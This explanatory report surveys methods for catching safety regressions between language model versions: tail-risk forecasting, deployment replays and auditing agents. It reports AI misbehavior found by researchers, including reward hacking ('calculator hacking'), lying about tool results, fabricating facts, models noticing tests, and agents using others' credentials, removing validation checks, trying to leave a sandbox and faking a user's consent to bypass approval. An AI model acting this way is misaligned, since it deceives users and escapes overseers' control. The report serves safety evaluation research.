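Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share of requests rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. With this many samples, an automated judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would report a failure on 63% of the requests even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

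Testing with only a few answers per request can also rank two models in the wrong order. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model at first complied with fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 answers per request. The same could happen with two versions of one model.

A developer with access to the weights can measure small elicitation probabilities more cheaply. Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers much more often. They then corrected for the alteration by importance sampling, which weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it:

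*p* ≈ (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ).

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are answers from the altered model, and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of an answer under the original and the altered model. With 500 answers, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

Failures can also cluster on particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of several arithmetic word problems. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, came from variants in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. For two other models, a single value accounted for 81% and 86% of failures on one problem each. To separate these failures from random errors, Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 24 answers to each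 variant, which filters out occasional errors but keeps those that recur on the same input. The tasks did not test safety, but repeated sampling can separate recurring safety failures from random ones in the same way.

### Why a larger sample helps little

If an update lowers a model's refusal rate from 99% to 0% in a situation that arises in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, the overall compliance rate rises by about 0.001 percentage points. A sample of 5,000 representative conversations misses the situation with a probability of (1 − 1/100,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

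Testers may miss the regression even if the sample of 300,000 conversations includes the situation once. If the model also gives a harmful answer in 0.1% of other conversations, the sample will contain about 300 unrelated failures. Detecting the regression from the overall rate alone, with 80% power, would take about 160 million conversations per version. Users would encounter it much sooner. In a product with a million conversations a day, compliance in this situation would rise from about once every ten days with the old version to about ten times a day with the new one.

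Fifty prompts written for the situation would reveal the loss, because the old version would comply with perhaps one and the new version with all fifty. Even three prompts would give strong evidence, since a model with a 1% compliance rate would comply with three independent prompts only one time in a million. The other 47 help detect partial losses and reduce the effect of unlucky wording, which can be large. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised the estimated elicitation probability from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

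The difficulty is knowing that a triggering situation exists and matters, and a larger sample is an inefficient way to find out. Replaying past conversations with the new version can also miss rare behavior. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's detection limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Someone who plants a trigger deliberately can choose an input that no tester would think of and no ordinary user would type.

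### Forecasting the riskiest request

A tester can sometimes predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* requests that a model will receive after release. They do this from a much smaller test set of *m* requests, none of which has to produce a failure. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always look safe in an ordinary test, but the model is much closer to failing on it than on a request with a probability of one in a billion. The method has five steps:

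1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test request.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score spreads out very small probabilities and has no upper limit, so extending a line of scores can never produce a probability above 100%.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share *S* of requests that score at least as high as each. For the *i*-th highest score, *S* is about *i*/(*m* + 1).
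4. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, to these ten points. The slope *a* is negative because fewer requests reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*, which gives ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert the result back with *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 requests, the fitted line puts the riskiest 1% at elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million and the riskiest 0.1% at 1 in 10,000 or more. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then multiplies −log *p* by two-thirds, where *p* is the elicitation probability of the riskiest request. The forecast for *p* is 0.2% among 10,000 requests, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

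Extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws, is the reason to expect a straight line. For a broad class of distributions, these maxima approach a Gumbel distribution, so the logarithm of *S* becomes nearly linear in the score. Other distributions lead to different limits. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with how regularly a language model's prediction error falls during training, so the choice needs experimental support.

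The test of the forecasting method covered 19 topics related to chemical and biological hazards, with 100,000 generated requests for each. When forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been very far off. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler baseline, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the requests instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

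These experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast how likely models were to choose power-seeking and similar actions on multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, with an average error of five percentage points.

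The same forecasts can cover improbable answers. Jones and colleagues use them to predict the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model answers each of *n* requests once. This risk can be high even if the chance for each request is small.

### When the test set lacks the trigger

Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Past usage may be a fair guide to ordinary requests, but attackers adapt to each model, and users bring new tasks to a version with new abilities. An update can therefore change both the model's behavior and the requests it receives, while a forecast based on the old requests reflects only the change in behavior.

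A forecast can fail even if test and deployment requests have identical distributions. If the invented example included a trigger that occurs in 1 of 100,000 requests and nearly always produces a harmful answer, a test set of 1,000 requests would have a 99% chance of not containing it. The ten highest scores, and the line through them, would then describe only the other requests. The forecast for a million requests would still be 6.5%, but about ten of those requests would contain the trigger, so the true worst-query risk would be close to 100%.

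Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyzed this problem by splitting the forecast error, measured as the predicted score minus the actual one, into

error ≈ *T* + *C* − *G*.

*T* is noise from the random positions of the highest test scores. With ten scores, *T* tends to be positive, which may help explain why about two-thirds of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high. *C* comes from curvature in the tail and can push the forecast in either direction. *G* is the effect of a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, and it can only make the forecast too low.

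In an experiment with known triggers, researchers told a small model to keep a password secret and made 0.32% of the prompts specially optimized attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The researchers also used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Either curvature or inputs missing from the test set could have caused this, so the result is better evidence that the forecasts are unreliable than that rare triggers are common.

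Schwarzer and Niekum respond by fine-tuning the model until its riskiest behavior follows the forecast line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. However, the training needs examples of the rare inputs, so it doesn't help with unknown triggers. They also point out that no forecast from common inputs can succeed if a model's behavior on those inputs reveals little about its behavior on rare ones.

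Angell and colleagues reported accurate forecasts for unseen requests, but under easier conditions. They reworded 309 requests 25 times each and randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to the test set. A given request had about a 1 in 7,500 chance of having no rewording in the test set, so the test set very probably contained some form of every request.

### Comparing forecasts for two versions

Jones and colleagues forecast each model's risk separately, but this report infers that their method could also serve as a regression test. A tester would send the same requests to both versions, fit a line to each version's ten highest scores, and compare the forecasts for the same number of requests. The invented example below compares the old version from above with a new version that looks safer in the test.

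| Number of requests | Riskiest request, old version | Riskiest request, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (within the test) | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 (within the test) | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% | 18.5% |

An ordinary test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly show no failures for either version. The forecasts suggest a regression because the new version's risk rises faster toward its most dangerous requests. But the two forecasts for a million requests differ by only a factor of three, and a single forecast can easily be off by more than that. Some of the error may cancel when both versions answer the same requests. The tester could check whether the difference persists by repeating the comparison on several separate sets of requests.

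The closest evidence comes from a different use of the forecasts, in which Jones and colleagues predicted which of two attacker models would find the riskier request within a fixed budget. They were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for a baseline that always made the more common choice. When the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. If comparisons between versions work about as well, they can warn of a large change but can't support a narrow non-inferiority margin.

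*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes another way to compare models. The method draws every model's prompts from the same artificial distribution and estimates how often each model's responses exceed a chosen severity. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates variations on them, and repeats the selection. If three rounds each keep 10% of the prompts and 40% of the final set exceed the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.04%. As few as 200 prompts were enough for an estimate.

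A developer could apply this procedure to two versions of a model, but Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long and repetitive responses, not harmful ones. They also warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often users will encounter the behavior. The method relies on near misses to guide it toward the worst responses, so it has nothing to guide it if a trigger has no effect until the prompt contains exactly the right phrase.

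### Choosing which situations to cover

Testers can also list situations in advance and test each one, however rare. This is a form of stratified sampling, which divides inputs into groups, or strata, and samples each separately. If stratum *h* makes up a share *w*ₕ of real use and has a compliance rate *c*ₕ, the overall rate is Σ *w*ₕ*c*ₕ. A representative sample contains each stratum in proportion to *w*ₕ, but a stratified suite can include fifty prompts from a stratum that makes up only 1 in 100,000 real uses. The tester can still calculate the overall rate from the weights, but must also report each stratum separately.

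Topic, language, conversation length, tool use and the user's age are natural ways to divide test inputs, because safety can change along one of them and not another. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. OpenAI separately assessed how GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests when it works as an agent and how it treats users under 18. *ASTRAL* (2025), which presents a tool that generates safety tests, defines coverage by harm category, writing style and persuasion technique. The paper notes that language could be added, since a model can be safe in one language and unsafe in another.

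The number of combinations of these features grows quickly. Twenty topics, ten languages, three conversation lengths, two settings for tool use and two age groups make 2,400 combinations, which require 120,000 prompts at fifty per combination. Adding five writing styles raises the total to 600,000 prompts. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) calculate in *STELLAR* that eight features with five values each produce over 390,000 combinations. At five seconds per test, testing each combination once would take more than 20 days. Running fifty prompts for each, one after another, would take about three years.

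Testers can reduce the number of prompts by covering every pair of features instead of every full combination. In the example with five features, fifty prompts for each of the 200 pairs of topic and language come to 10,000. If testers spread each group of fifty evenly across conversation lengths, tool use and age groups, each of the 2,400 combinations still gets about four prompts. That is enough to notice if the model stops refusing entirely in one combination. But if its compliance rate there rises only from 1% to 20%, it will still refuse all four prompts 41% of the time. Testers should therefore use more prompts for combinations where a failure would do the most harm, such as a minor discussing suicide in a long conversation.

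A test suite can cover a broad category and still miss particular situations within it. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) collected 56 safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that prompts could test 29 of them. The 97 prompts they took from a public test set on the same broad subjects covered only 17 of those 29 claims. A developer could use such claims as a list of situations and write prompts for each one that the suite misses.

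Moshood and colleagues also tested 1,836 altered versions of the prompts on both models. Automated graders flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but appeared to comply with the altered version. Human reviewers confirmed that the altered prompt kept its harmful intent and the model complied in only 19 of them. These 19 cases still contradicted six of the nine claims that the prompts covered and that could be tested by checking whether a model refused.

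System cards can supply only situations that someone has already thought of. Nobody would have listed the fraction 2/7 as a risk, and Kim and colleagues found it because they could run every variant of a short arithmetic problem. Developers cannot run every variant of a conversation, so they also need active searches such as those run by OpenAI's auditing agents.

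## Replaying past conversations with a new version

Testers who can't list every risky situation in advance can take situations from real use. In a deployment simulation, a developer replays past user conversations with a new version to estimate how it will behave after release. OpenAI tried this on its own releases and published the results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026).

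### How a replay works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
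4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze a grader for each one, and record the share of replies it flags as the predicted rate.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the predictions.

The last step makes it possible to prove the developer wrong. A forecast of 25 hateful replies per 100,000 is a prediction about what users will see, while a score of 92% on a regression suite is not.

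An ordinary suite misses a failure if nobody thought to write a prompt for it. A replay uses what users asked, so for failures that ordinary use can trigger, coverage depends on how many replies the developer generates and how well the audit detects bad ones. If a behavior occurs in a share θ of replies and the audit detects each case with probability *s*, the chance of missing every case in *N* replies is about exp(−*N*θ*s*). A behavior with a rate of 1 in 10,000 will occur about 20 times in 200,000 replies. An audit that detects half of the cases will almost certainly find it, but one that detects 1 in 20 will miss it 37% of the time. Generating more replies can make up for a weak audit, and it takes computing power instead of people to write prompts. But the formula treats each case as a separate chance of detection. If the audit never flags the behavior as wrong, *s* is zero and more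 replies won't help.

### How OpenAI tested its forecasts

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all using the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and nine mostly concerned deceptive behavior, such as inventing a tool's output. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply of each conversation.

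The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April predictions.

They compared the replay with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's challenging prompts, a suite built from difficult conversations, and covered nine categories of disallowed content. The other assumed that each rate would not change from the previous version.

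### Predicting the direction of change

The researchers first examined rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive versions. In the nine categories that both methods covered, there were 13 such changes over three updates. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of these large changes.

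Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, all on extremism. The models never failed those prompts, so the suite could not register any change, even though the rate of extremist content in real use rose or fell by a factor of 2.5 or more with each update. Without those three cases, the replay got 9 out of 10 changes right and the challenging prompts got 7. Of the 14 smaller changes, the replay got 8 right and the challenging prompts got 9, so neither was much better than a coin toss.

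A developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large, so it is more useful to know how far to trust a predicted rise or fall. This can be worked out from the published rates for the nine categories. The replay predicted 11 rises, of which 9 happened. It also predicted 16 falls, but the rate rose in 5 of those cases. A predicted rise was therefore a good reason to investigate, but a predicted fall was weak reassurance. In the worst of the five cases, the replay predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the actual rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

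### Predicting the rates

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI also reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to predicting 15 cases per 100,000 when the true figure is 10.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every version, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will score well. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The geometric mean errors are also close, at factors of 1.75 for the replay and 1.80 for the repeated rates.

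The following table shows some of these forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
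| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the replay predicted the new rate to within 5%. A developer who assumed no change would have missed a serious regression. But the replay failed to predict that encouragement of emotional reliance would more than double.

The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the replay would beat the "same as last version" forecast overall. They scored each predicted rate *p* against the *K* cases found in *N* real replies by

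−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

where a lower score is better. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, and the test gave no support for the hypothesis (*p* = 0.66). Common behaviors carry the most weight in this score. The replay's success on lying about tools was almost exactly canceled by its failure on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

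The replay did better than the "same as last version" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split is partly built in, because a forecast of no change is necessarily more accurate when rates change less. The results still suggest using the replay to look for large changes and ignoring small predicted ones.

The comparison with challenging prompts favored the replay (*p* = 0.047), but this is weaker evidence than such a *p*-value would usually be. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and fixed a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. They say the result should not count as confirmatory. They also corrected a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts that had favored the replay. Before the corrections, the *p*-value for the first hypothesis was 0.20.

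### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases.

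When the researchers later ran their audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, they found calculator hacking, so a replay before release would have revealed the problem. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the audit can find unknown failures, because it is a single case of a fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit.

The same behavior then produced the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected a large drop when the rate had more than tripled. The researchers acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

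### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because users' conversations changed after the release. Write *r*(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations that users had with GPT-5.2, *r*(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it continues conversations from its own release, and *r*(5.4) for its actual rate in use. Then

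*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The first factor on the right measures the effect of changing only the conversations, and the second measures the effect of changing only the environment while keeping the conversations comparable. The two can partly cancel out if one is above 1 and the other below.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. Engineers can work on this kind of error, unlike the error that comes from not knowing in advance what users will ask.

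The full breakdown requires traffic from the new version, but a developer can check the environment earlier by having the old version continue its own past conversations and comparing the result with its known rates. OpenAI did this for the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The replayed rates for GPT-5.4 differed noticeably from its real ones, and OpenAI describes the method in the system card as experimental, with estimates that are sometimes significantly biased. A developer could also use the comparison to correct the forecast. If the old version's replayed harassment rate is two-thirds of its real rate, the new version's predicted rate should go up by half. Applied to the nine disallowed-content categories for GPT-5.4, this correction would have reduced the typical error only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4, and it would have made the estimates for some categories worse.

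Rates also drift while a model is in use. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one release than they changed from one release to the next. System prompt updates may explain some of this. The researchers sampled conversations from long periods, and they now think the most recent traffic would probably have given better forecasts.

### Whether models recognize a replay

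Since the conversations are real, a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. The researchers checked this with GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about being graded or monitored.

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
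|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests included two groups of alignment tests and several tests of programming and mathematics. Many were recognizable as tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the classifier mislabeled as tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

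This was the easiest case for a replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new version continues conversations in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies, and a difference in style could be a clue that the conversation is a replay. The results also come from chat, where the model needs few outside tools.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Agent sessions are harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and online services, and the developer can rarely restore all of these to their earlier state. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

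OpenAI's solution is to have a second model invent the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools while GPT-5.5 did the work. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any errors that occurred at the time
- a copy of the code as it stood then, in which the simulator can run commands
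- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to online services

To measure realism, they showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable judge might detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

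The GPT-5.5 card shows how a developer can use such a replay as a regression test. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continued the same internal coding sessions, and a monitor rated their misbehavior from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse in several categories, almost entirely at low severity. OpenAI grouped the flagged sessions by situation and action to find out what had changed. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. A list of specific behaviors is more useful to engineers than an overall rate because it suggests what to train against.

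The 53% reduction in severe misbehavior that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra also came from replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it regressed in one category, with more frequent flags for searching for credentials.

This replay was less convincing to the models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, while the rate in the original sessions was 0.76%. Several models had produced those sessions, so the figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI puts more weight on the realism test, in which the judge, this time GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. It also reports nearly identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated sessions. But by December 2026, OpenAI was warning that inconsistencies in simulated tool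 responses can reveal the test and change a model's behavior. It concluded that developers must keep improving the simulation and checking that the results still predict behavior in real use.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have access to ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to the release of their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The misbehavior rates predicted from these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat predictions were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

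*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. Replaying the old conversations also revealed new failures. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although WildChat's users had never talked to a model that did this.

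The predictions were much worse for behavior involving long tasks and tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. In six such categories, the average error was about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Outsiders also can't read the models' private reasoning. Withholding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

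A public collection of conversations also makes it possible to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising because Petri tests for serious misbehavior in invented scenarios, while WildChat consists of everyday chats. The WildChat results may reflect something that also predicts serious misbehavior, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't settle which explanation is right, and they warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models.

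WildChat is useful for regression testing because it never changes, so an outside group could run every new release on the same conversations and compare the results. The main risk is that developers may have trained on the conversations.

### What a replay misses

The ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex and every conversation with an attached file. This replay would therefore not detect that a new model had become careless with uploaded medical records.

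The replay stops after one response, so it can't show how a user would have reacted or whether the model would have given in after a third request. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary. Users' reactions can also reveal unknown failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find failures from these reactions, which is possible only after release.

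Changes in how users conversed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused only moderate errors, but the two models offered users much the same abilities. The researchers warn against expecting the same accuracy when a new version can do something its predecessor could not.

OpenAI gives two figures for the rarest behavior it can detect, and they measure different things. The lower figure is 1 in 200,000 messages, or 0.0005%. At about that rate, a replay of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. The higher figure, 0.003% or about 1 in 35,000, comes from the audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic after release. OpenAI assumed that this audit would detect any new behavior that occurred at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behavior with a rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average, and the probability of fewer than ten occurrences is 0.5%. OpenAI allowed for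 up to ten new behaviors, which keeps the total chance of missing one below 5%. The audit found nothing new, but this rules out new behaviors above 0.003% only if the assumption about the audit is correct, and calculator hacking is the only evidence for it.

The lowest rate at which a replay can detect a regression differs from both figures. With 200,000 replies from each version, an unpaired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has doubled only if the old rate was at least 12 per 100,000. Seven of the 20 categories were below that rate in GPT-5.2, including self-harm and sexual content involving minors. For rare triggers, the researchers suggest sampling more of the riskier conversations and correcting the estimate for this. That would still miss any failure that past conversations can't trigger.

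**Privacy.** OpenAI automatically removed account details and identifying information before the replay and published only overall rates. This protects users but prevents outsiders from checking the grading or repeating the study. Removing personal details can also distort the results, as OpenAI suspected when GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate more facts than GPT-5.4. Sheahan and Carroll propose that developers test public collections of conversations against their private traffic, so that outsiders know which predictions they can trust without seeing private chats.

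## Searching for failures that no test lists

To find failures that past conversations don't trigger, a developer can use auditing agents or compare the internal workings of the two versions. Both methods can detect a lost disposition even when no one knows in advance which input would reveal it.

### How an auditing agent works

An audit usually involves three models. The auditor sets up a situation and plays every part in it except the target, which is the model under test. A judge reads the transcript and scores it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool of this kind. A researcher gives the auditor a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario, such as a patient who believes the doctor is poisoning them. The auditor writes the target's system prompt, sends the first message and invents the results of any tools the target uses. If the target behaves well, the auditor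 can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The judge scores the transcript on 36 dimensions by default, including deception of the user and cooperation with misuse, and researchers read the worst cases.

A fixed suite can't adapt in this way, but adaptive auditing has drawbacks. Anthropic found that early auditors asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal, or badgered targets into behavior that mattered only if it arose unprompted. The auditors were also poor at inventing strategies, so Petri worked best with specific seed instructions. People still chose the situations, and the search was open-ended mainly in what happened within them.

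In its December 2026 post, OpenAI describes giving its auditing agents considerable computing power and letting them change the task and environment between attempts. The agents found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked progress, trying to leave a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI also uses these sessions to check whether its safeguards would catch the behavior. The post doesn't attribute the failures to particular versions, so readers can't tell whether any were regressions.

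### Audits of successive models

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed the tool's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compared models from several developers and found that recent generations did better than their predecessors on most dimensions. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rarely cooperated with misuse or deceived users, which earlier generations did much more often.

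Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share weights but have different safeguards, reports a larger audit. The auditors were Mythos 5 and a variant trained without safeguards, and Mythos 5 was also the judge. In some sessions, the target had real tools on isolated computers. The three published audits differ considerably in design.

| Audit | Scenarios | Auditor models | Judge models | Sessions per target |
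|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 111 | 5 | 5 | 555 |
| January 2026 | 181 | 2 | 3 | 362 |
| September 2026 | about 2,100 | 2 | 1 | about 4,100 |

In July 2026, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model on this kind of audit. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior, though better than Mythos 5. It cooperated somewhat more with misuse, accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify, and was slightly more likely to bypass steps that required human approval. But it less often ignored explicit constraints or falsely claimed to have finished a task.

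Anthropic's monitoring of internal use provides some support for the finding about approvals. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit consent, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. Such attempts to get around restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The audit identified a kind of misbehavior that occurs in real work, but nobody could have estimated its frequency from the audit's scores.

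### Why an audit does not measure frequency

An auditor chooses situations that might make the model fail, so the failure rate depends on which situations are chosen. Suppose 40 of 2,000 scenarios give the model access to someone else's password, and the model uses it in half of them. The failure rate is 1%. If 400 scenarios gave the model that access, the rate would be 10% for the same model. For this reason, Anthropic calls the absolute values of Petri's scores largely arbitrary and recommends using them to compare models.

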